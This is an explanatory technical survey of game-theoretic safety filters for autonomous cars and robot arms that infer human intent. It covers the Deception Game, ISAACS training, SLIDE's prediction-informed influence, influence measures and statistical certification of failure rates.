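The assumption relies on the car getting evidence of what a person might do before they do it; the car's belief doesn't restrain the person. Suppose a car starts out nearly certain that people don't cross highways. By the time somebody begins to cross, their earlier movements should have given the car enough evidence to assign crossing a meaningful probability. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero removes the assumption and restores the worst-case analysis. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference method on a large dataset.

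Ordinary behaviour can violate the hypothesis. A Segway rider who stops for a second looks like a pedestrian. In the example, the probability the car assigns to a Segway then falls to 0.12, and the car stops guarding against speeds above 2 metres per second. If the rider then sets off at 8 metres per second, a single observation raises that probability to 0.98, but in that second the rider has already covered 8 metres when the car had allowed for only 2.

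The car never permanently discards a type. Suppose the person has moved at −4 for a second, so the probability of "pedestrian" has dropped to 0.12 and the car no longer expects them to turn back. If they now stop, which a rider may also do, the probability returns to 0.5 and the car again guards against upward speeds. This sequence satisfies the hypothesis at every step, so $V$ accounts for it before it happens. The contingency planners that Hu and colleagues use for comparison drop an unlikely type permanently.

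In this example, though, recovery works in only one direction. Once the car has ruled out a Segway, it expects speeds between −2 and 2, and no speed in that range favors a rider over a pedestrian. Apart from measurement errors, only a speed outside that range can lead the car to consider a Segway again. $V$ is therefore computed as if the exclusion of the more dangerous type were permanent, even though the running belief would correct itself.

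### The belief-space Isaacs equation

The Isaacs equation from the first section now applies to the joint state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max\Big\{\, \ell(x),\ \max_{a \in A}\ \min_{h \in \hat H(z)}\ V\big(F(z,a,h)\big) \Big\}\Big\}$$

Given both actions, $F$ computes the next physical state of the car and person, along with the updated belief. The inner minimum is over $\hat H(z)$, which depends on the state, rather than over a fixed set $H$. The full equation also guards against small, bounded errors in motion and measurement.

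The function $\ell(x)$, also new, is zero or more once the car has reached its target, a point 85 metres along the road. With this term, $V(z)$ is zero or more only where the car can reach the target without failing first, so stopping forever doesn't count as success. The safety-only version that Hu uses in 2026 omits this term and has the same form as the original equation.

The failure set still contains only physical states, so a wrong belief doesn't count as a harm in itself.

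If the inference hypothesis holds and $V$ is exact, a car that starts with $V(z) \ge 0$ can always reach its target safely. The proof is the induction from the first section, applied to $z$ instead of $x$. It still holds when a control bound widens during the encounter, provided the widening follows from the belief updates in $F$. This solves the problem that the roundabout filter had when a yielding driver sped up.

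The belief-space game improves on a worst-case filter by ruling out some sequences of actions. A worst-case filter must allow for a pedestrian who moves up at 2 metres per second for one second and then runs down at 8 metres per second. In the belief-space game, the pedestrian's motion in the first second is evidence that they are walking, which rules out the run that follows. A car that is far enough away to wait for this evidence can have a positive $V$ where the worst-case analysis finds no safe strategy.

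### Acting to reveal and acting to hide

Each action in this game affects both where the agents are and what the car knows, which control theorists call *dual control*. The pedestrian in the analysis wants to cause a failure, so they may pass up a direct attack now to keep the car uncertain and exploit that uncertainty later. The car may accept a detour if it forces the pedestrian to reveal their type.

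Hiding their type limits where the person can go. With the numbers above, the evidence depends only on how far they have moved from the start. Both types keep a probability of at least 0.2 only if the person stays within about 1.4 metres of a point that moves down at 2 metres per second. After three seconds, a person who has stayed ambiguous throughout must be between 4.6 and 7.4 metres below their starting point. Without hiding, they could be anywhere from 24 metres below it to 6 metres above it.

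Hu and colleagues describe a simulation in which both sides behave this way. For the first 4.4 seconds, the person alternates between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements, and the car can't rule out either type. The car then turns left, and the person moves up to block it, which only a pedestrian can do. A pedestrian can come back down at no more than 2 metres per second, so the car turns right and passes in front of them.

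The car's only evidence is how the person moves. The left turn worked because this opponent wanted a collision and had to follow the car to get one. Somebody who ignored the car would have revealed nothing in response, but they also wouldn't have been chasing it.

Deception can also help a player in games that researchers solve analytically. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information*, study two attackers who try to reach a line while one defender tries to catch them both. The defender can see how fast the attackers are moving but doesn't know their top speeds, and the best order in which to catch them depends on those top speeds. From some starting positions, attackers who move slowly at first can lead the defender to choose the wrong order, and more of them then reach the line than if the defender had known their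 top speeds from the start.

### Five dimensions, solved on a grid

Hu and colleagues first simplified the road crossing enough to solve it on a grid. Three coordinates describe the car, one gives the person's position along a line, and the fifth is the probability of "pedestrian".

The researchers compared four policies computed at the same grid resolution. The optimistic policy assumes the likelier type. The contingency policy drops unlikely types and guards against the rest, and the worst-case policy always guards against both types. They tested each policy on the same 1,000 random combinations of starting state, initial belief and true type. They then repeated the trials with a person who broke the inference hypothesis by taking actions from types with probabilities as low as 0.05, when the car's threshold was 0.2.

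| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Worst-case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the worst-case policy and only about 5% slower than the optimistic one. It was also safer and faster than the contingency policy. This is the best evidence for the idea itself, because all four policies came from an accurate solver and their differences reflect their assumptions about the person.

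When the person violated the hypothesis, the policy failed in 33 trials and the contingency policy in 37, a difference too small to show that either is safer. The worst-case policy still never failed because it did not rely on the hypothesis.

### Training against an adversary

The full road-crossing problem is too large to solve on a grid, so Hu and colleagues approximate $V$ with neural networks. They use *ISAACS* (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), from Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022). The method relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, here in a simulator.

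ISAACS trains three networks together. One controls the robot, and another controls an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The third, the *critic*, estimates the safety value of a given state and pair of actions. After each simulated step, the program stores what happened. It then adjusts the critic so that its estimates agree more closely with the Isaacs equation. It also adjusts the robot's network to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary's network to lower it.

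The critic learns a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\, g(x) + \gamma\, \max_{a}\ \min_{h}\ \min\big\{\, g(x),\ V(f(x,a,h)) \,\big\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly less than one. This suits the equation to reinforcement learning because errors in the estimates shrink with each exact update, but it also gives less weight to distant failures. If the margin is 5 now and a failure with a margin of −1 is certain in 20 steps, $V$ would be 4.3 with $\gamma = 0.9$, which looks safe, but −0.9 with $\gamma = 0.999$. As $\gamma$ approaches one, the equation approaches the original.

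Hsu and colleagues update the adversary more often than the robot's policy, so that the adversary has time to adapt to the robot. This preserves the order of moves in the Isaacs equation, where the other agent reacts to the robot's action. They also keep a leaderboard of earlier policies for both sides and choose the robot's opponent from it at the start of each simulated run. Otherwise the robot might learn to beat only the latest adversary.

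For the Deception Game, the simulator also runs the belief update at every step and enforces the inference hypothesis. For example, if the adversary chooses a speed of −8 when the control bound is −2 to 2, the simulator moves the person at −2. The car's network receives the belief and the physical state, so it can learn to respond to both.

### What a learned safety function loses

A learned $V$ is only an estimate, so the proof that a car using an exact $V$ stays safe no longer applies. Hsu and colleagues measured the errors on a simulated race car whose state had five physical coordinates and no belief, which made the problem small enough to solve exactly for comparison. The exact solution used about 91 million numbers, while the networks had about 70,000 parameters.

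The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%, so most of its errors were on the cautious side. Even so, the controller failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states when it faced the exact worst-case disturbance. The learned adversary was weaker than the exact one, so in simulations against it, the controller survived from 12% of the states where the exact adversary would have won.

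Hsu and colleagues then used 395 starting states to test several filters based on these networks. Intervening whenever the learned value fell below zero kept the car safe in 94% of runs. Raising the cut-off to 0.05 increased this to 100%, but the cut-off has to be tuned by hand and doesn't guarantee safety.

Another filter also reached 100%, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the networks being accurate. Before allowing an action, it simulates the learned fallback policy for the next 50 steps (5 seconds) and computes a region around the simulated path that contains every deviation the permitted disturbances could cause. It allows the action only if the whole region avoids the failure set. Hu (2025) defends this kind of runtime check in *From Gambits to Assurances* on the grounds that neural filters are black boxes and hard to make safe by design.

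In the Deception Game trials, the learned policy drives the car directly, without this check. Adding it would be difficult because a person who might move at 8 metres per second would make the region grow so fast that it would soon cover the road. By comparison, the race car's disturbances were small modelling errors that could shift its position by at most 0.1 metres per second in each direction.

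Training can also fail before it produces a usable policy. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn in *MAGICS* that simple adversarial training can oscillate instead of converging, and that most earlier neural safety methods had no convergence guarantee. Their algorithm provably converges if it starts close enough to a solution, but it may not find the best solution, and the resulting $V$ may not be accurate everywhere.

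### Eighteen dimensions and four kinds of opponent

The full road crossing has 18 coordinates, of which 7 are physical and 11 are probabilities. Only 9 of the probabilities are independent. The car keeps one belief about the person's type and a separate one about which of nine goals along the edges of the road the person is heading for, so it can't represent a belief that links the two, such as "either a rider heading for the near corner or a pedestrian heading for the far one".

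Hu and colleagues trained all four policies with reinforcement learning and ran each one in 1,000 random trials against each of four simulated people:

- The modelled adversary uses a network trained to exploit the car's belief, but obeys the inference hypothesis.
- The unmodelled adversary uses the same network and may break the hypothesis.
- The physical adversary tries to cause a failure but takes no account of the belief.
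- The noisily rational person walks or rides to a goal, with some randomness.

In the table, the first number is the failure rate. The number in brackets is the incompletion rate, which counts both failures and trials in which the car hadn't finished after 10 seconds.

| Opponent | Optimistic | Contingency | Worst-case | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled adversary | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
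| Unmodelled adversary | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Physical adversary | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Noisily rational person | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

Against the modelled adversary, the Deception Game policy failed about a quarter as often as the worst-case policy and almost never ran out of time. Its 5.7% failure rate also gives a measure of how much safety is lost by learning the policy instead of computing it exactly. The exact policy in five dimensions had no failures under the same hypothesis, although the larger problem is harder in other ways too. According to Hu, the adversary in these trials keeps the car's belief close to even odds, so that the car is slow to identify the person's type.

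The ranking reverses when the adversary may break the hypothesis. The Deception Game policy then failed in 36.4% of trials, over four times as often as the worst-case policy. An opponent who knows the car's belief can wait until the car has ruled out an action and then take it. The worst-case policy avoided most of these failures, largely by making little progress. It completed only 15.6% of its trials, compared with 63.6% for the Deception Game policy.

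The worst-case policy failed in some trials, although an exact worst-case policy never fails from a state in its safe set. Some trials may have started outside that set, or the network may have learned a poor policy. Hu and colleagues don't separate these causes or explain why the policy failed less often against the adversary with more freedom (8.1%) than against the restricted one (22.3%). Failures include leaving the road, so they may not all be collisions.

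The difference between 5.7% and 22.3% therefore reflects both how well each network learned its task and the value of tracking beliefs. It doesn't show that guarding against fewer actions is safer in principle. With exact solutions, the worst-case policy was the only one that never failed in either set of trials.

The 36.4% matters more if real people often act in ways the car has ruled out. Few pedestrians try to cause a collision by exploiting a car's belief, and the policy failed in only 0.5% of trials against the noisily rational person. But that person was also simulated, and real people might violate the hypothesis by accident. Hu has since certified a bound on this policy's failure rate against the adversary, which a later case covers.

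Hu and colleagues also show a trial in which the car recovers from a badly wrong belief. The car starts with a probability of 0.92 that the person won't cross and 0.01 for each of the eight other goals, which are all below the threshold of 0.05. An observation would have to be about five times as likely under one of those goals as under the rest to raise that goal to the threshold. The person does cross, and later turns abruptly toward a goal that the car has ruled out, which violates the hypothesis.

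The Deception Game policy restores the missing goals in time, slows down and gets past the person. The optimistic policy collides with the person after 6.2 seconds and the contingency policy after 6.7. The worst-case policy stops when the person walks to the middle of the road and is still stopped when time runs out. The Deception Game result shows that recovery is possible after a violation, but recovery often fails in the trials against the unmodelled adversary.

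### An intersection with 200 dimensions

The last study replaces Bayes' rule with a neural network called Motion Transformer, which predicts how road users will move. It uses 1.1 seconds of traffic history to produce 64 possible trajectories for the next 8 seconds, each with a probability. Hu and colleagues tested it on a scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. In the scene, an automated car has to cross an intersection while a human driver approaches from the other side.

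Each predicted trajectory is a hypothesis about what the driver will do. The program works out the acceleration and steering angle needed to follow it, and lets the driver deviate from them by up to 2 m/s² and 0.1 radians. The simulated driver can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and steer by up to 0.5 radians either way, so one hypothesis covers at most 8% of the possible actions. The control bound combines the hypotheses that remain likely enough.

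The physical state of the two cars takes 8 numbers. The other 192 come from the predictor, which gives an acceleration, a steering angle and a probability for each of the 64 trajectories.

The policy has to handle less information at once than this total suggests. The program merges overlapping trajectories and ignores those with a probability below 0.05. At most 20 can reach that threshold, so at most 60 numbers remain.

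The 200 numbers are also too few in one respect, because the predictor's next output depends on recent traffic history that they don't fully capture. Two situations with the same 200 numbers could therefore lead to different beliefs a moment later. The Isaacs equation assumes that the current state and the actions determine what comes next, so it has no exact solution on these coordinates. Reinforcement learning can still train a policy, because it only needs to run the predictor and observe the result.

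Hu and colleagues first trained the car to stay on the road and reach its target with no other driver to avoid, and found that training was unstable without this step. They then compared the result with a worst-case policy and with a conventional planner that replans around the latest predictions at every step. In the main test, the adversarial driver suddenly turns left across the car's path:

- The Deception Game policy anticipated the turn at 0.3 seconds and kept its speed down. When the driver slowed to block it at 1.5 seconds, it had room to get past.
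- The worst-case policy also got through, with more violent swerves.
- The conventional planner crashed.

In two further tests, the worst-case policy swerved off the road. The conventional planner failed every test against the adversary. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the planner treating each prediction as settled, even though the driver could change the next one by moving slightly differently. Small departures from the predicted movement could quickly cause a sharp shift in the network's forecast. When the other car instead replayed a real driver's recorded path, all three policies crossed safely.

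The demonstrations use one intersection, with hand-written target and failure sets. The study gives no failure rates, and nobody could compute an exact solution to check the learned policy against. Its success at 200 dimensions shows that the training method can run with a modern predictor in the loop, which is a much weaker result than computing the exact safe set in five dimensions.

Hu and colleagues also tried scenes with a third vehicle. The car treated the nearest vehicle as its opponent, while the other followed the predictor's most likely action, so the car never faced two hostile drivers at once.

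## Two arms at one table: influence on the person

The car in the Deception Game could make a person reveal what kind of road user they were, but it could not change where they wanted to go. Robots can sometimes change a person's goal too. If two people reach for the same mug and one will clearly get there first, the other will often take a different mug. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a robot arm that uses this effect deliberately. The method, SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments), lets the robot steer a person's choice as long as it can still avoid a collision if the person doesn't go along.

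A robot arm and a simulated human arm must each reach one of four objects on a table, two mugs and two bottles. Neither knows which object the other is trying to reach. The robot succeeds if it reaches any object within 15 seconds, and the failure set contains collisions between the arms.

The human is a program that prefers a different type of object from the robot's. It keeps a belief about which object the robot is heading for. If the robot's most likely target has a probability above 0.3 and is the same type as the human's own target, the human switches to the object the robot seems least likely to be heading for. A robot that moves early toward a bottle can therefore turn the human away from the bottles.

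### Prediction with and without the robot's plan

The predictors in the earlier pedestrian cases forecast what a person will do from what has happened so far. *Conditional behaviour prediction* also takes a plan the robot is considering and forecasts what the person will do if the robot carries it out. It estimates $P(h \mid x, \mathbf{a})$ instead of $P(h \mid x)$, where $\mathbf{a}$ denotes the robot's planned actions.

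Suppose the person at the table responds to the robot like this (the numbers are only for illustration):

| | Person takes a mug | Person takes a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plans to take a bottle | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Robot plans to take a mug | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Plan unknown, both equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that guards against every choice with a probability of at least 0.2 must guard against both if it uses the bottom row. If it uses the top row, it can plan to take a bottle and guard only against the person reaching for a mug. The difference is largest before the robot moves, because once it is moving, its recent movements also provide an ordinary predictor with some information about its plan.

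In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) developed the method for traffic. They trained a neural network on 19 million recorded driving scenes, and in most scenes they gave it the path one car later took. This reduced the error in predicting the other cars' movements by about 10%.

A predictor trained this way learns which movements occur together, which can differ from what one driver causes another to do. In recorded traffic, drivers tend to merge when someone is already leaving them room. A network could therefore learn that merging makes other drivers yield, and a robot relying on it would overestimate its influence. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes more generally that conditioning on an action does not by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody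 took.

Pandya and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they generated their own data, having found few large datasets of people and robots sharing a workspace. They drew the starting goals at random and wrote the rule for how the human responds. A version trained on recordings of real people would have to deal with the problem.

### A control bound that depends on the plan

SLIDE's predictor receives the last second of both hands' movements, the positions and types of the objects, and the robot hand's planned path for the next two seconds. It returns several courses of action the human might take over the next second, each with a probability. These courses of action are the hidden states $\theta$, and their probabilities form the belief.

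For each one, SLIDE collects the likely trajectories and takes the lowest and highest torque they contain at each joint, much as the roundabout filter does with acceleration and turning rate. It then combines the ranges for every course of action that is likely enough:

$$\hat H(z,\mathbf{a}) = \bigcup_{\theta\,:\; b(\theta)\,\ge\,\epsilon} H_\theta(x,\mathbf{a})$$

The game adds only $\mathbf{a}$ to the Deception Game. The robot can now shrink the set of actions it has to guard against by choosing a plan that people give way to. The game still rewards reaching a target and relies on the inference hypothesis, and Pandya and colleagues also train their policy with ISAACS.

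On 100 test runs, the average width of the bound at a joint was about 12.5 with an unconditional predictor and 8 with the conditional one, out of a physically possible maximum of 20. Most of the reduction came while the human kept to one goal, when the width fell from about 12 to 7. It fell only from about 13.7 to 12.8 around the moments when the human switched goals. Knowing the robot's plan therefore seems to help the predictor mainly to rule out changes of goal, and much less to predict how the human will move during one.

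During training, SLIDE also approximates the robot's plan in the formula with a simple path to whichever object is closest to the robot. If the robot is turning away from a nearby bottle toward a more distant mug, the predictor still forecasts how the human would respond to a robot heading for the bottle. The forecast reflects the robot's new target only once the mug becomes the closest object.

### One thousand reaches

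Pandya and colleagues ran SLIDE and four alternatives in 1,000 random trials each. The worst-case policy solves the same game with no predictor. The unconditional policy is built like SLIDE, but its predictor does not take the robot's plan as input. The Safe Set Algorithm is an older type of safety filter that they tuned by hand.

| Policy | Collisions | Reached an object | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
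| No safety layer | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safe Set Algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Unconditional predictions | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27% faster than the worst-case policy. It had 19 collisions and the worst-case policy had 14, a difference too small to show that either is safer. The Safe Set Algorithm performed poorly, partly because its hand-tuned version sometimes required more torque than the arm could produce. Pandya and colleagues expect that a better-designed version would come close to the worst-case policy.

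Almost all of the time saved came from conditioning on the plan. Adding a belief with unconditional predictions reduced the mean time by only 0.1 seconds, and conditioning reduced it by another 0.6. (Each policy is a separately trained network, so some of this could be due to how well the training went.)

The worst-case policy left less room for improvement at the table than on the road. It finished 97% of its trials here, but fewer than half in the 18-dimensional road crossing, even against an ordinary pedestrian. The robot arm is stronger than the human arm and can choose among four objects, so it can usually reach for one even under a very cautious policy.

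In one set of runs from the same starting position, the worst-case policy holds the arm back from all the objects until the human has moved out of the way. The unconditional policy goes for the nearest object, a yellow mug, and then has to wait for the human to clear it. SLIDE goes for the blue bottle that the human is reaching for. After 1.2 seconds the human gives up on the bottle and turns to the yellow mug, which leaves the robot's path clear.

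### A human who will not switch

The human in those trials followed the same rule as the one in the training data. Pandya and colleagues also tested SLIDE, again in 1,000 trials each, with two humans who broke that rule:

- The stubborn human never changes goals. SLIDE collided in 1.8% of trials and took 2.0 seconds on average, almost the same as before.
- The adversarial human always goes for the object it thinks the robot wants. Collisions doubled to 3.8%, and the mean time was still 1.9 seconds.

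In one run with the stubborn human, the robot first tries to push the human toward a red bottle. When this has no effect, it backs off after a few time steps and takes a blue bottle instead. It can do this because the control bound includes every course of action that is likely enough, so the policy has trained against humans who don't take the most likely action.

This is encouraging, but the adversarial human is a mild opponent. It follows one fixed rule and has no information about the robot's control bound, unlike the unmodelled adversary the Deception Game policy faced. Pandya and colleagues didn't run the worst-case policy against the two new humans, so it's unclear whether that policy would have done better. They suggest that a future system could switch to it when the predictions turn out to be poor.

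### Thirty-nine inputs and 61 hours

SLIDE's networks take 39 numbers as input, of which 24 describe the physical situation and 15 describe the belief. An exact solution would be infeasible even without the belief, because two arms with two joints each already have four angles and four speeds.

Training ran on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. It took about 5 hours for the worst-case policy, 28 for the policy with unconditional predictions and 61 for SLIDE. Adding the belief and its predictor multiplied the training time by more than five, and making the predictions conditional roughly doubled it.

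The number of coordinates can't explain that last step, since both policies with a predictor have 39 inputs. A likelier reason is that SLIDE has to compute a two-second plan for the robot at every simulation step before it can get a prediction. This computation is done before the robot is put to use, but it would have to be repeated for a new workspace or a new model of the human.

Like the Deception Game's learned policy, SLIDE has no proof behind it. Pandya and colleagues leave to future work checking the learned value function and calibrating the predictor.

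### Real people learn to resist

SLIDE assumes that people respond to a given plan the same way every time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues tested this assumption with real people and a different controller in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025). They programmed a simulated car to slow human drivers down by playing a Stackelberg game, as in the roundabout case but with the robot as leader. Forty-five people took part online and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals, each meeting the car 36 times.

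The car influenced people at first, but the effect faded. By the end, the online participants chose to pass it more often and the drivers made significantly more progress along the road. The drivers had practised beforehand until they scored at expert level, so they were probably learning about the car rather than how to drive. At the roundabout, the online participants rarely yielded even at the start.

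Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that keep their influence by being harder to predict. Eleven people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that sometimes gave way at a distance and sometimes only at close range. This drone had to back up for less time than a predictable one. In a driving study with 20 people, a car that planned for how drivers would adapt was still slowing them down after 30 encounters in each setting. The drivers found it less predictable than the alternatives and felt they had to change their own behaviour more.

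If people at a real table learned to push back in the same way, more and more of their actions would fall outside SLIDE's control bound, and the robot would be most likely to misjudge the people who knew it best. SLIDE has been tested only in simulation, and there appears to be no later study of it with real people.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, object that unpredictable robots narrow safety margins and lose people's trust. Their controller, for cars that merge in front of the same drivers again and again, estimates whether a driver has come to see the car as assertive or as a pushover. It then minimises a weighted cost:

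$$C = \lambda\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\lambda)\, C_{\text{trust}}$$

The first term is high when drivers think they can exploit the car, and the second is high when the car's behaviour is erratic. In a study with human participants, drivers trusted this car significantly more than cars designed only for influence, and it performed its task about as well. Mun and colleagues also ran it on full-size electric vehicles over ten repeated merges.

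### The constraint covers collisions only

By SLIDE's definition, nothing went wrong when the robot took the blue bottle. The failure set contains no state in which a person ends up with something they didn't want, so the robot may steer people's choices as much as it likes if the arms don't touch. Pandya (2025), in *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, starts from the harm that recommendation algorithms have done through social media, but for robots still treats safety as the avoidance of physical harm. (A later case covers harms to what a user believes.)

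A second mug is only a slight inconvenience to the human at this table. The same method would matter more if a care robot used it to steer a patient away from what they had wanted to do. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which draws on a literature review and focus groups, identifies this kind of steering as a threat to people's autonomy, especially when they don't notice it, as children and elderly people may not.

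Influence can at least be measured. Tolstaya and colleagues define the degree of influence as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D = \sum_h P(h \mid x,\mathbf{a})\, \ln \frac{P(h \mid x,\mathbf{a})}{P_0(h \mid x)}$$

Here $P_0$ is the prediction made without knowing the plan. In the example above, plans to take a bottle and to take a mug both score 0.37, even if the person wanted a bottle all along and the robot takes a mug to leave the bottles to them.

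*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) instead compares what a driver does with what they would do if the robot car weren't there. If a person alone at the table would take a bottle 90% of the time, the robot's plan to take a bottle scores 1.76 and its plan to take a mug scores zero, which fits the intuition much better.

What counts as polite can depend on the baseline used to measure inconvenience. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) penalizes a robot car for the inconvenience it causes a human driver. If the baseline is a robot car that keeps its speed, the courteous car goes first, because the human would have had to slow down anyway. With a different baseline, it lets the human go first.

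The robot weighs these penalties against its own progress, so a large enough benefit to the robot can outweigh them. A safety constraint would have to set a limit. The Isaacs equation could include one, since a designer could extend the failure set to any state in which $D$ has exceeded some maximum. The robot would then have to track what the person would have chosen without it, a hidden state that becomes harder to infer once the robot has begun to interfere.

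No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to set such a limit. Mun and colleagues' controller uses its hard constraint to protect the robot's own task, and it trades off influence against trust. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (Geldenbott and Leung, 2024) sets a strict "inconvenience budget", but this limits how much the robot may inconvenience itself for people.

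In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot uses influence to learn people's goals, steering them toward situations where their next move will reveal what they want. For instance, pancakes and muffins start with much the same steps, so a kitchen robot tries to bring the person sooner to the step where the recipes differ. This steering could make a robot safer and more helpful, but a strict limit on $D$ might forbid it.

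*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that whether influence is manipulation depends on whose interests it serves, so detecting influence is not enough to assess it. This is the main difficulty with any numerical limit, because turning someone away from a hot pan could produce the same value of $D$ as turning them away from the bottle they wanted.

A robot can also influence a person openly. Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, apply a safety filter to the goals a person gives a robot. If the value function indicates that the robot would probably fail to pick up a requested red bowl, the robot offers the most similar object it can handle, such as a brown bowl. The person can then accept or refuse. Jeong and colleagues designed this method for requests that a robot can't safely carry out, and it would be slower than SLIDE when two arms are already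 reaching for the same bottle.

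## Certifying the pedestrian filter

The learned safety functions in the last two cases are unproven, but Hu gives a statistical guarantee for one of them, the 18-dimensional filter from the road crossing. The guarantee comes from running the finished system thousands of times in simulation and counting the failures, so it doesn't require the network to be accurate or the car's belief to be correct.

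### From test runs to a failure rate

The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound future ones. Suppose a robot has predicted 19 people's walks and its largest error was 80 centimetres. If a twentieth person differs from the others only by chance, each of the 20 walks is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new error has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 80 centimetres. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a new error is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of $n$ earlier errors with probability $k/(n+1)$. The rule holds for any predictor, however bad, and any distribution of errors.

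The rule requires only that the new walk and the old ones be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. If the first 19 people were adults and the twentieth is a child, the rule doesn't apply.

The 1 in 20 figure is also an average over all the sets of 19 walks the robot might have seen. A robot that happened to see 19 very predictable people would be wrong more often. Hu's version accounts for this variation separately. It extends a method Lin and Bansal developed for filters without beliefs.

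It starts by drawing a random starting state, including both agents' positions and the car's belief, from the states where the learned $V$ is above a chosen cut-off. It then simulates 10 seconds in which the filter supervises the car and a trained adversary controls the person. If the margin $g$ ever drops below zero, the run counts as a failure. After $N$ runs with $k$ failures, the program looks for the smallest failure rate $p$ that satisfies

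$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} \le \eta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true failure rate were $p$. When that probability is very small, the true rate is almost certainly lower than $p$. The confidence parameter $\eta$ sets the threshold for "very small", and is the largest acceptable chance that a lucky set of test runs produces a false bound.

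With no failures, the formula reduces to $(1-p)^N \le \eta$. The 14% in the roundabout case came from applying this to 20 interactions without a collision, with $\eta$ at 5%. A thousand runs without a failure would give a bound of about 1.15%, even with $\eta$ at one in 100,000.

The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, so 20,000 test runs give the same bound in 18 dimensions as in three. But the result is a probability rather than a guarantee for every state.

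### Direct certification

Hu first applied this to the whole learned safe set, with a cut-off of 0.1 and $\eta = 10^{-5}$. The system failed in 438 of 20,000 runs, or 2.19%. The formula gives a certified failure rate of at most 2.66%, so the filter is at least 97.34% safe. Ten times as many runs with the same share of failures would lower the bound only to about 2.3%.

Most of the failures had one cause. In 475 runs, the person at some point took an action outside the control bound that the car had inferred, and 338 of those runs ended in failure:

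| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference held throughout | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Inference failed | 475 | 338 | 71% |

One way to certify higher safety is to raise the cut-off, so that the filter operates only where $V$ is higher. With a cut-off of 0.7, the certified safety rises to 98.7%. But a higher cut-off shrinks the safe set everywhere, including in the many places where the car's inference works well and the filter was already safe.

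### The trusted inference region

Hu instead removes the states where the inference is likely to fail. A classifier looks at a starting state and predicts whether the person's actions will stay inside the inferred control bound for the whole run. The *trusted inference region* contains the states that pass both tests:

$$\Omega = \{\, z : V(z) \ge c \ \text{ and } \ T(z) \ge 0 \,\}$$

where $c$ is the cut-off and $T$ is the classifier's output, which is 1 if it expects the inference to hold and −1 if it doesn't. Hu trained the classifier on a million random starting states, labelled by simulating what happened next. On 200,000 further states, it was wrong 0.92% of the time.

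The certification then runs as before, except that every starting state comes from this region. With the same cut-off of 0.1, 107 of 20,000 runs failed, which lowers the certified upper bound on the failure rate from 2.66% to 0.79%.

A poor classifier can't make this guarantee false. The formula only counts failures among starts from the region, however the designer chose it, so a classifier that trusts the wrong states produces more failures and a worse bound. (The designer does have to fix the region before running the tests.)

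In 101 of the 107 failures, the inference was wrong and the classifier missed it. In the other 6, the inference was right, compared with 100 such failures in the direct test. Hu doesn't discuss this drop, but the classifier seems to also remove states that are hard for the filter even when the inference is right, perhaps because a person who is about to do something surprising is often already close to the car. Almost all the remaining risk comes from wrong inferences, so a better predictor or classifier would probably improve the bound more than a better approximation of $V$.

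### The starts that the filter turns away

The better figure applies only to encounters the system accepts. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states in its own test. The car checks once, at the start of an encounter. If the state is outside the region, the car either does not use the filter, which in assisted driving means handing control to the human driver, or switches to a more cautious filter certified for that state.

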